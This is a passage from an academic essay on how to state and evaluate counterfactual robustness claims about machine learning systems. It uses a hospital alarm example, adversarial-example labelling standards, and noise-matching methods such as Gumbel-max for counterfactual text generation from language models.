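Another kind of closeness gives a very different answer. In a model that von Kügelgen and colleagues credit to the psychologists Lucas and Kemp, each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a new value from its ordinary distribution. Suppose that severity is 2 for one patient in five and 1 for the rest, and that offset is independently 2 for one device in ten and 1 for the rest. With s = 0.5, the probability that severity explains the reading is 68%. It is between 67% and 69% for every s below 1, because either explanation needs only one change and a severity of 2 is twice as common as an offset of 2.

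### Arguments over backtracking

Fatemi and colleagues object that the user must choose the backtracking conditional and that this choice changes the answer. In the alarm example, the answer for one patient and one sentence is 4%, 24% or 68%, depending on which conditional is used. Their alternative, designed for explaining a model's decisions, looks for a single input that is close to the actual one and has similar background values. But the user still has to choose how to measure both distances and what weight, λ, to give the second.

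One way to avoid the choice is to borrow the region reading and require the specification to hold under every explanation in a stated set. The alarm fails this test if the set includes a larger offset. The same paper shows that when the background values can be worked out exactly from the observed ones, one of the backtracking solutions always matches the intervention. For the alarm, that solution changes only the offset. A claim that holds under every backtracking explanation therefore also holds under the intervention.

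Backtracking requires less causal knowledge in one respect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three models in which two variables always have the same value. In one, the first causes the second, in another, the second causes the first, and in the third, a background variable causes both. Backtracking gives identical answers in all three because it uses only the relation between the background values and the results. For the same reason, it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of the two variables directly.

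Backtracking also produces more natural inputs than intervention does. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to pictures of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. When backtracking makes the strokes brighter, they also become thicker, whereas an intervention on brightness would leave them as thin as before. A classifier could read the thick, bright digit correctly and misread the thin, bright one, so the claim that it would have worked on a brighter digit could be true under backtracking and false under intervention.

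Backtracking gives no answer when the antecedent breaks the model's equations. Suppose an attacker adds noise to a retinal photograph, and no eye, lamp or camera in the model could have produced that noise. Then no earlier conditions make the antecedent true. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest giving each variable a switch. When the switch is in its ordinary position, the variable follows its equation. In any other position, the variable takes an imposed value. Backtracking to a different switch position then has the same result as an intervention, provided the other background values stay the same. The modeller can also specify which equations are more likely to fail.

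Von Kügelgen and colleagues present backtracking as a complement to interventions. They consider interventions appropriate for showing an applicant what to change to get a loan, and backtracking more promising for diagnosing or contesting a decision. Robustness claims can require either method. "Would the alarm have been right if the sensor had drifted?" requires an intervention, while "Would the alarm have been right on one of the nights when it shows a 3?" requires backtracking, because the answer depends on how such nights usually arise.

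### Two answers from one account of closeness

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, get both kinds of answer from closest alternatives like those Lewis used. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. A background variable determines who throws. Would the bottle have shattered if Billy had not thrown?

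Changing only the closeness relation can change whether the bottle shatters. If the closest alternative has to keep the background variable at its actual value, Billy's equation fails, Suzy still throws, and the bottle still shatters. If the closest alternative is instead the one where neither throws, all the equations hold, but the background variable has changed and the bottle stays whole.

Halpern and Pass also show how to prevent backtracking without altering that relation, by adding the background facts to the antecedent. For example, the antecedent "Had Billy not thrown, and had the background been as it was" rules out Suzy staying at home. Someone who wants to allow some backtracking can fix only some of the earlier facts.

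An ambiguous robustness claim is easy to clarify by stating what is held fixed. "Had the reading been 3 and the severity still been 1, the alarm would have been right" is false whether we intervene or backtrack. "Had the reading been 3 and the offset still been 1, the alarm would have been right" is true if we backtrack, because the severity then has to be 2. Both versions state their assumption, so anyone who disagrees can object to it directly.

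### How people understand such claims

To study whether people backtrack, psychologists have described a simple device to them. Component A switches on B and C, and either of those is enough to switch on D. All four are running, and people are asked whether D would have operated if B had not. On the intervention account, A and C would still have been running, so D would have been too. On the backtracking account, B would have been off because A was off, so C and D would also have been off.

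*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado) describes two earlier studies with opposite results. In one, 80% of participants said D would still have occurred. In the other, almost all said it would not have operated. The studies differed in question order. Participants in the first answered about D before A, while those in the second chose their own order and mostly started with A.

Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated the second study with 40 people and got very similar answers. They then fixed the order in which 320 new participants considered the cause, A, and the effect, D. People backtracked more when they had to consider A first. Most of those who went straight to D did not backtrack.

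In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues later fitted four models to those 320 people's answers. The models differed in whether they backtracked and in whether they treated a person's earlier answers as facts about the imagined situation. The model that did both best predicted answers in conditions it had not been fitted to, with an average error score of 64.6, compared with 72.2 to 77.2 for the other three and 83.2 for random guessing. Someone who has just said that A would have been off tends to stick to that answer and infer that D would have been off too.

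Wording also matters. People backtracked less when the question said that B had "failed", which suggests a fault in B itself, than when it said that B "had not operated". They also backtracked less when A usually, rather than always, switched B on. Edwards and Rips, in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, likewise found that participants avoided breaking links that always work.

These experiments used abstract devices, and hospital staff judging a real alarm may reason differently. Still, a questionnaire may get more favourable answers if "Would the alarm have been right?" follows "What could have produced a reading of 3?" than if it appears alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention a further suggestion from the psychological literature, that people prefer to backtrack exactly when doing so makes the claim true. That would favour the alarm's manufacturer, whose claim is true only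 if the patient would have been sicker.

### Whether the system stays the same

So far we have kept the alarm's threshold at 2.5. But somebody set that threshold, probably by looking at earlier readings. Suppose the manufacturer placed it halfway between 2, the usual reading for a patient with severity 1, and 3, the usual reading for severity 2. If every device had always had an offset of 2, those readings would have been 3 and 4, and the threshold would have been 3.5. The alarm would then have been silent at a reading of 3, which is correct for our patient with severity 1.

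The sentence "Had the offset been 2, the system would have met its specification" is therefore false if it means that the offset changed tonight, but true if it means that the offset had always been 2. The first reading is about the finished system, and the second is about the procedure that produced it. A hospital that has already installed the alarm needs to know whether the sentence is true on the first reading, while one choosing between manufacturers might want to know about both.

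Freiesleben and Grote similarly distinguish testing robustness from improving it. In their chest X-ray example, an auditor tests a fixed model on images from other scanners. If the model fails, the developer might alter the backgrounds of the training images and train a new one. Good results from the new model don't mean the old one would have worked.

An intervention on tonight's reading can't affect a threshold that the manufacturer set last year, but a backtracking explanation can if it goes back far enough. If the readings are higher because a supplier changed the sensor two years ago, the training data would have been different too. If the developer retrains the system every month, even a recent change eventually affects the model, so a claim about the system needs a date or a version number.

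### Outputs that change later inputs

A system's outputs can also affect what it receives next. Suppose the log for our patient covers two hours. In the first hour, the severity was 1, the reading was 2, and the alarm correctly stayed silent. In the second, the severity was 2, the reading was 3, and the alarm correctly sounded. Would the alarm have been right in both hours if the offset had been 2 in the first hour?

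A tester who edits the log changes the first reading to 3 and leaves the second alone. On the edited log, the alarm makes one mistake, a false alarm in the first hour. In the hospital, a nurse would have answered that alarm and, finding the patient well, might have recalibrated the device to remove the offset. In that case, the severity of 2 in the second hour would have produced a reading of 2, and the alarm would have stayed silent for a patient who needed help. The test misses this more serious mistake because it uses a second reading that would not have occurred.

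Machine learning researchers call such effects *performative*. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to help decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Patients at high risk, or those who distrust algorithms, might go elsewhere, and the model would then be used on a different population from the one it was trained on. In other cases people adapt on purpose, for example by making small transactions to raise their credit score. Developers often respond by retraining the model on the new data, but the new model also affects people's behaviour. Stable states, in which a model performs well and its predictions cause no further shift, exist only under very demanding conditions.

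The effects of an output don't matter to a claim about that output alone, because they come later. They do matter to a claim about a whole night or year if they change later inputs. Anyone making such a claim then has to say how people would have responded to the outputs, or else limit the claim to the first output after the change.

### Antecedents that are too vague to evaluate

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman argued that the question of how long people would have lived with a lower body mass index has no definite answer until someone specifies how they would have reached it. Two people could reach the same index by different means and have different risks of dying. Studies that estimate the effect of body mass index on mortality rely on *consistency*, a condition that fails if a person's outcome at a given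 index depends on how they reached it.

"Had the reading been 3" is open to the same objection, since a larger offset and a more severe illness produce the same reading and opposite verdicts. In a 2018 reply, Pearl defended the question about obesity. On his view, a variable's effect is a property of the causal model, and it makes sense whether or not anyone can change that variable on its own. Diet and exercise also affect health in ways that don't go through body mass, but this is a reason to add those paths to the model. VanderWeele and Hernán took a different approach in 2013, showing that a comparison that mixes several versions of a treatment can still be interpreted as the average effect when people receive the versions in the proportions found in the population.

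Both replies work for the alarm. The intervention has a definite result because the alarm receives only a number and the model determines what happens to the severity when someone replaces the reading's equation. Averaging over explanations also gives a definite result, such as the 68% above, as long as the speaker says where the proportions come from.

Pearl's reply helps less with "had this photograph been darker", because brightness is a summary of the pixels and many different images have the same average brightness. A dim room, a small pupil and blood inside the eye could all darken the picture by the same amount but would produce different images. Brightness has no equation of its own that we could replace while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. We therefore have to specify which process would have darkened the photograph before we have an input to give the system.

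Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that researchers often ask how a decision would have differed if a person's race or gender had been different, although some dispute whether such attributes are causes at all. They suggest backtracking for these cases because it doesn't require intervening on the attribute. It still requires choosing which earlier conditions would have been different, and for race or gender that choice is no less controversial.

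### Stating the background conditions

A robustness claim has fixed its background conditions when two people who agree about the causal model can't reach different verdicts by imagining different situations. That takes five statements:

- **The origin of the change.** Name the process that would have produced the new input, or say that someone would have edited the input directly. If several processes are possible, say whether the claim covers all of them or give their probabilities.
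- **The earlier facts that stay the same.** "The severity is still 1" does more than "other things being equal".
- **The other inputs.** Say whether they keep their recorded values or change along with their causes.
- **The version of the system.** Say whether the model is the one already in use or one that its developer would have trained under the changed conditions.
- **The period.** Give the number of outputs that the claim covers, and say how people would have responded to the earlier ones.

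One such claim about the alarm is that if this device's offset had been 2 at nine o'clock tonight, with the patient's severity still at 1 and the threshold still at 2.5, its first response would have met the specification. This claim is false. The corresponding claim with the severity changed to 2 and the offset left at 1 is true. Both verdicts assume that 2 would still have been the severity at which the alarm should sound.

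## Which specification applies in the changed situation

Suppose the patient had been sicker, with a severity of 2, an unchanged offset of 1 and a reading of 3. The alarm would have sounded. Even with every fact settled, it is unclear whether the system would "still have met its specification", because its response could have to match any of three things:

- the response it actually gave, which was silence
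- the response that was actually correct, which was also silence
- the response that would have been correct for the sicker patient, which is to sound the alarm

The system passes only if the third is what counts.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of failure in research on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. Let h(x) be the classifier's output for an input x and c(x) the correct label. The classifier fails at the altered input x′ if h(x′) differs from h(x) under the first definition, from c(x) under the second, and from c(x′) under the third. These definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged.

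A case-level robustness claim implies that the system was right in the factual case, so its output h(x) equals the correct label c(x). That leaves two possible standards for judging its output on the changed input x′, the *carried-over* label c(x) and the *recomputed* label c(x′).

A tester who sees only the alarm's readings must either carry over the old severity or work it out from the new reading. At a reading of 3, the system counts as wrong if the tester carries over the old severity of 1, and right if the tester calculates the severity as R − 1 = 2. Which method is appropriate depends on the background conditions.

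### Constancy and correctness

With carried-over labels, a system that makes no errors can count as fragile. Suppose the device shows only whole numbers and its offset is always 1. The alarm then responds correctly to every reading. But with carried-over labels it isn't robust at radius 1 around a reading of 2, because it correctly sounds at 3. Diochnos and colleagues prefer recomputed labels for this reason.

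*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so if the original label is carried over to the changed input, even the correct function fails at every input.

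A classifier can also keep its output constant and be wrong. Diochnos and colleagues analyse classifiers that answer "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1, when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose the classifier's list has 20 bits, but the correct rule needs only one of them. By their formula, someone would have to change about ten bits on average to change the classifier's answer. Yet it is wrong on roughly half of all inputs, because it almost always answers "no".

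Carried-over labels remain popular because they are easy to get. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a tester needs only the classifier and the correct label of the original input, whereas recomputing the label requires knowing the correct labels of inputs outside the data. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Researchers therefore prove more limited properties, such as local robustness.

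The data may not determine the recomputed label. In another example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every input are equal, so the rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" fit the data equally well. Flipping one of these bits makes the rules disagree, so any classifier contradicts one of them. For any classifier, an adversary who can flip a single bit can make it fail at least half the time under at least one of the two rules.

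### When a small change alters the right answer

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) points out that researchers usually assume, without saying so, that small changes preserve the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for models that researchers considered highly robust. They looked for *invariance-based adversarial examples*, which are slightly altered inputs whose correct label changes while the model's output stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

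The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test image. In one version, no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. At the 0.4 limit, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones were successful.

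The researchers then tested a model with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, it would give the original label to every image within the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched them only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label, which is no longer correct for many of these images.

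Training for robustness seems to have made this problem worse. On the program's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while one robust model did so only 8% of the time. Models that Tramèr and colleagues trained to withstand larger changes also did worse on such images.

A smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem, because distances between images don't match the differences people see. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of the same size to a photograph of a goldfinch, one of which replaces the bird with a pineapple while the other adds noise that nobody would notice. A radius that includes the noise also includes the pineapple. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes adapting the requirement to how far apart the classes are in the data. That can exclude the pineapple from the region, but it then excludes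 the harmless noise too. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that fits human labels perfectly is as hard as solving the classification task.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) base the training goal on how people would label the altered image. Ideally, a model should keep its output if people would still give the image the same label, change its output if they would change theirs, and face no requirement if they couldn't label the image. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A model trained with a standard method to keep its output under changes of up to 16/255 per pixel had 65% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with 81% for a limit of 8/255.

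One training method lets the model's output change on strongly altered images. Since people can't label every image during training, the method uses the model's own predictions in place of human judgement. On one large network, accuracy under attacks meant to preserve the human label was 35.3%, compared with 30.9% for the leading earlier method. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was practically the same for both.

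Addepalli and colleagues treated changes of up to 8/255 as too small to affect the correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even these changes can affect it. Their best model correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after an attack within that limit. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 images it got wrong, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, the model gave the same answer as most of the human raters, but the benchmark counted it as wrong.

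This was a small study, and the team assumed that people would still give the other 7,371 images their original labels. If some of those labels had changed too, the model was wrong on images that the benchmark counted as correct.

### Inputs with no correct answer

Most of the remaining invalid images showed no clear object, so they had no label to recompute. The same is true of pure noise, a digit halfway between 3 and 5, and a retinal photograph taken with the lens cap on. Albarghouthi points out that most possible combinations of pixels are meaningless noise.

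Suppose someone claims that a model would have graded every photograph in a region correctly, and the region includes a completely black one. We could count the claim as false, exclude the black photograph, or say that the claim about that photograph has no truth value. For the last option, we assume in the table that the whole claim is false if there is any definite mistake, and undefined if there is no definite mistake but at least one case is undefined.

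| Photographs in the region | Count as a failure | Exclude the input | Allow no truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black, the rest graded correctly | False | True | Undefined |
| One black, one clear one misgraded | False | False | False |
| Only the black one | False | True | Undefined |

If the black photograph counts as a failure, the claim that the model would still have worked is false for every possible model, because no grade would have been right. Counting it as a failure is reasonable only if the model could have done something better. If the clinic requires the model to reject unreadable photographs, "unreadable" is the correct output, and a model that grades the black photograph has made a mistake.

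Exclusion is common in formal definitions. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, an altered input counts as an adversarial example only if it belongs to the same class as the original and that class is not "nonrelevant". Tramèr and colleagues assign unlabelable inputs to a "garbage class" and exclude them from their definition of invariance-based examples. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that "Had the lens cap been on, the model would have graded every photograph correctly" becomes vacuously true, because exclusion leaves no inputs for the claim to cover.

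The choice also affects measured accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images, which raised their model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If we instead count the model as right where it agreed with most of the human raters, its accuracy is about 76.5% when we count the ambiguous images as failures, or 80.1% when we exclude them.

If we allow some claims to have no truth value, we don't have to call the model right or wrong when neither description fits. But a single black photograph can then leave a claim about thousands of clear ones without a truth value. When an image blends two classes, we can call an output correct if it would be correct under either label. For example, an image halfway between a 3 and a 5 has no correct digit, but "odd" is correct either way. Lewis's account treats tied alternatives the same way.

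One version of global robustness excludes some inputs through an extra "not robust here" output. Boetius and Leue suggest that this may suit some applications because it permits unstable behaviour on "rubbish class" inputs that contain only noise. However, the network's own output determines which inputs are exempt, so a network that gives the extra output for every photograph satisfies the definition, even if all the photographs are clear. The definition also allows the network to classify noise as a healthy eye, provided that it gives nearby inputs the same class or the extra output.

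*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers inputs altered so heavily that they are far from any natural data, yet the model still confidently gives the original label. The paper describes this prediction as correct. It does match the label carried over from the original input, but if people can no longer tell what the altered image shows, there may be no recomputed label to match.

### Standards that could have been different

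The hospital chose the alarm's specification, which is to sound for patients with a severity of at least 2. In a different situation, it might have chosen another threshold. Suppose an epidemic would have given our patient a severity of 2 and led the hospital to reserve alarms for a severity of 3 or more. The reading would have been 3 and the alarm would have sounded. That would be correct under the hospital's actual threshold of 2 but incorrect under the threshold of 3 it would have used in the epidemic.

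Whether a system would still have worked on different inputs should usually be judged by the specification we actually use, even if people would have used another one in the changed situation. Otherwise a system could count as meeting its specification merely because people would have expected less of it. If nurses on a noisier ward would have learned to put up with false alarms, their tolerance wouldn't make the alarm any more accurate. Similar reasoning applies to the old riddle about how many legs a dog would have if people called its tail a leg. The usual answer is four, because we describe the imagined dog using our own meaning of "leg".

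Some specifications are about what people want at the time. For example, a filter may be meant to remove posts that its users find offensive. Whether it would also have worked in another country depends on what users there find offensive, even if the posts are identical. Across a whole population of posts, this difference in standards is a concept shift.

When people supply the labels, we also need to know what they are judging. Suppose a panel of specialists sees signs of moderate disease in a bright retinal photograph but would have missed them in a darker photograph of the same eye. If the correct grade is whatever the panel would say about the photograph in front of it, as with Kawamoto's labelling oracle, then darkening the photograph changes the correct grade, and a model that missed the same signs would be right. If the correct grade depends on the patient's disease, it stays the same,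 because the lighting doesn't affect the disease. The panel's verdict on the dark photograph is then only evidence of the correct grade, and weaker evidence than its verdict on the bright one.

For a handwritten digit, the correct label for an altered image may be whatever people see in it, but their answers depend on how they are asked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered images fooled people only when their viewing time was limited. The label also depends on how much agreement is required. If Tramèr and colleagues had required 90% agreement instead of 70%, they would have found the same number of changed labels or fewer, and more images might have ended up with no label.

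Someone writing a claim can state which standard it uses, such as "by the hospital's threshold on 1 March" or "by whatever threshold the hospital would have used during an epidemic". A writer who uses the second standard also has to explain how the hospital would have chosen that threshold, which no test of the alarm can show.

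## Claims about systems that behave randomly

The alarm discussed so far always gives the same response to the same reading, but many machine learning systems can respond differently to the same input. A language model usually picks each *token*, a word or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

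Suppose the hospital's new alarm sounds with probability 0.2 at a reading of 2 and 0.6 at a reading of 3. Tonight the severity was 1, the reading was 2, and the alarm was correctly silent. If the reading had been 3 and the severity still 1, the alarm would have had to stay silent again to meet its specification. We can't tell whether it would have stayed silent, even though we know the severity and both probabilities.

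### "Would" and "might"

Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about this alarm, as they do about tied readings. Stalnaker accepts *conditional excluded middle*, so he holds that either the alarm would have sounded at 3 or it would have stayed silent, although nothing in the world determines which. He later defended this by treating a sentence as true only when it is true on every acceptable choice of the closest world. The whole "either/or" sentence is true on every such choice, but neither half is.

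Lewis rejects the principle. For him both "would" claims are false, because the alarm might have sounded and might not have.

In *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues from this link between "would" and "might" that most ordinary claims about what would have happened are false. He reasons that if someone had let go of a cup, it would have had a minute chance of flying sideways, according to physics. It might therefore not have fallen, so it is false that it would have fallen. By the same argument, "the alarm would have stayed silent" is false whether its chance of a false alarm is 60% or one in a billion. Lewis tried to block such cases by counting worlds with *remarkable* flukes as less similar to ours, but a single false alarm is not remarkable.

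The problem is especially serious for language models. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) follows the common assumption that a model gives every token a probability above zero. Under this assumption, a model that samples from all tokens might have produced any text in reply to any prompt, so the claim "it would not have revealed the password" is never true. Developers often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which can make some claims of this kind true.

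A natural reply is to read the claims as being about chances. "Had the reading been 3, the alarm would have had a 40% chance of staying silent" is true even if Hájek is right, and a specification can set a maximum chance of failure. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb counts the plain "would" claim as true when the chance is high enough, but this creates a problem when results are combined. If a system has a 99.9% chance of being right on each of 1,000 independent inputs, all 1,000 claims could count as true, even though its chance of getting every input right is only about 37%.

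### One silent alarm, three answers

The 60% chance of an alarm at a reading of 3 leaves out the fact that the alarm was silent at 2. Whether that fact changes the chance depends on how the alarm produces its randomness.

Suppose the alarm's software draws a number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The alarm sounds at a reading of 2 if U is at most 0.2, and at a reading of 3 if U is at most 0.6. Since the alarm was silent at 2, we can infer by abduction that U was above 0.2. That leaves a range of length 0.8. Within it, the alarm would have sounded at 3 if U was between 0.2 and 0.6, a range of length 0.4. The probability that it would have sounded at 3 is therefore 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

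If the software instead makes an independent draw for each possible reading, the silence at 2 doesn't change the probability, which stays at 0.6. In a third design, the alarm sounds at 2 when U is at most 0.2 but at 3 when U is above 0.4. Silence at 2 still means that U is above 0.2, and the alarm would have sounded at 3 for U between 0.4 and 1, so the probability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The table gives the expected results for 1,000 patients like ours, all with a severity of 1.

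| Relation between the draws | Silent at 2, would sound at 3 | Sounds at 2, would sound at 3 | Total alarms at 3 | Probability for our patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.5 |
| Fresh | 480 | 120 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Matched in reverse | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0.75 |

No design can give an answer outside this range. Let q be the probability that the alarm would sound at both readings. It would then be silent at 2 and sound at 3 with probability 0.6 − q, so the answer for our patient is

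(0.6 − q)/0.8.

The smallest possible q is 0, and the largest is 0.2, because the alarm can't sound at both readings more often than it sounds at 2. So the answer is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the chance that the alarm would still have been right is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Testing can't narrow this range. A million runs at each reading would confirm the 0.2 and the 0.6, but we already treated those numbers as exact when we calculated the bounds. Each run uses only one reading, so we never see what the same draw would have produced at the other. Testing the same patient at 2 and then at 3 doesn't help, because the software makes a new draw the second time.

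For a population-level claim, the 0.6 probability of a false alarm is enough. "Had the reading been 3 for all 1,000 patients, about 600 would have had a false alarm" is true under all three designs. But the number of the 800 patients with a correct response who would have kept it depends on how the draws are related, and is 400, 320 or 200 depending on the design.

The ambiguity shrinks as the system becomes more reliable in the factual case. If the alarm sounded only 1% of the time at a reading of 2, the range for our patient would be 0.596 to 0.606. Almost every draw would then produce silence, so we could learn very little about the draw from it.

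### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to quantities of this kind in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). Two models can make the same predictions about everything observable under each treatment but differ in how they relate one person's responses to the two treatments. No data could favour one model over the other, so Dawid argued that scientific conclusions should not depend on the difference. Decisions about future patients do not require knowing it either. A hospital choosing an alarm needs to know the 0.2 and the 0.6, but not how the draws are matched. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite Dawid for the view that statements combining incompatible situations are fundamentally unscientific.

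One answer is that such statements have some testable content. Ordinary test data show, for example, that it is wrong to say our alarm would have sounded with probability 0.9. Another is that some institutions can't avoid the question. As Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, a malpractice case requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach of care. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive and scans were less likely to have saved her. An estimate based only on population rates would ignore that information. Haugh and Singal calculate upper and lower bounds for her case, which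 respects Dawid's point while still giving a partial answer.

Pearl answers that a counterfactual predicts what happens when the unobserved factors stay the same, and sometimes they do. Computers are an unusually good example. If the alarm's software saved tonight's U, an engineer can enter a reading of 3 with the same U and see whether the alarm sounds. Under the matched design, it would have sounded if the saved value was 0.37 but not if it was 0.8. The probability of 0.5 reflected only our ignorance of U. Dawid's objection is much stronger when the randomness comes from a patient's body, or when nobody outside the company can inspect the software.

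Even with a saved draw, the answer depends on a detail that users have no reason to care about. If the manufacturer switched from the matched design to the reversed one, the alarm would sound exactly as often at every reading, but the case-level claim for a given U could change from true to false.

### More than two outcomes

With only two outcomes, one extra assumption, *monotonicity*, determines the answer. Here it means that a higher reading never prevents an alarm that would otherwise have sounded. Whenever the alarm would sound at 2, it would then also sound at 3, so q is 0.2 and the probability is 0.5. Oberst and Sontag call the assumption plausible in some settings but untestable.

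They wanted something similar for systems with many outcomes, where the result of using a single draw U depends on the arbitrary order in which the outcomes are listed. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program can give each outcome a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 with length equal to its probability, then return the outcome whose segment contains U. Suppose it returned outcome 2. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the other action would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have produced outcome 4. The first result is also odd, because the action made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

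Oberst and Sontag rule this out with *counterfactual stability*. Let p be the actual probabilities and p′ the changed ones. If outcome i occurred, a different outcome j could have replaced it only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

so the change must have favoured j over i. They satisfy this condition with the *Gumbel-max* construction, named after a bell-shaped but lopsided probability distribution. For each outcome j, the system draws an independent noise value g_j from that distribution and then returns the outcome with the highest total

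log p_j + g_j.

This produces every outcome with the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the same noise, replace p with p′ and see which outcome now has the highest total. If the alarm's noise was 0.1 for silence and 1 for sounding, the totals at a reading of 2 are −0.12 and −0.61, so the alarm is silent. At a reading of 3 they are −0.82 and 0.49, so it would have sounded. When nobody recorded the noise, we sample values consistent with the outcome that occurred.

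For our alarm, Gumbel-max gives a probability of 0.5, since *TACC* (2026) notes that the couplings it compares coincide when there are two classes. This is the most favourable answer for the manufacturer. If the patient had been sicker at a reading of 3, sounding would have been correct, and 0.5 would have been the least favourable answer. Because stability makes the outcome that actually happened more likely to recur, it makes a system look more reliable when the right answer stays the same.

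Oberst and Sontag used the construction to look for faults in a learned treatment policy for sepsis. They simulated 1,000 patients, and standard methods wrongly rated the learned policy above the one used to treat them. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it also identified the patients, about 10% of the total, who had died and who, according to the model, would have lived under the learned policy. In one such case, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model had no data on glucose. The method was useful here for choosing cases for a doctor to review, which doesn't require its counterfactual claims to be true.

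### Counterfactual text

A language model's sampler fits the same construction, with one noise value for each token in the vocabulary at each step. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every step, change part of the text and replay the noise. Reusing the original random seed is not enough, because the changed input may have a different number of tokens.

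In one story, researchers changed the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve. With fresh noise, the plot diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the stories then drifted apart. Lyra ends up alone, while Maeve regains her lost love. Across 4,000 outputs for each of two models, reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did. The researchers also had a model invent people for a census, then changed each person's sex. Most of the men would have had the same income or a lower one if they had been women. The number who would have lost income depends on how the noise is matched, but the average change in income does not.

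Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt. They inferred random noise that could have produced an existing sentence, then fed that noise to an edited model. One edit was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Among the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the museum, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The edit also altered text on unrelated subjects by roughly 10–15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one version into the other.

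These results describe the models under one way of matching the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the standard probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But they accept that samplers can work in other ways, and defend their choice mainly because it is simple and has long been used in research on human decisions.

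Haugh and Singal show that stability can allow counterfactuals it seems designed to exclude. Without treatment, a patient's outcome is "bad", "better" or "best" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With treatment, these become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If an untreated patient's outcome was "better", stability allows the conclusion that treatment would have made it "bad", even if doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. Haugh and Singal also found that mechanisms other than Gumbel-max are stable, so stability alone doesn't determine the answer.

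*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a case where Gumbel-max raises an outcome's probability from 0.6 to 0.65 when that outcome could have occurred but didn't. With no assumptions, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The paper adds a rule that if a possible outcome didn't occur, this can't make it more likely in the counterfactual situation. Together with stability, the rule brings the probability back to exactly 0.6. For our alarm, the rule alone would exclude the reversed design and leave a range of 0.5 to 0.6.

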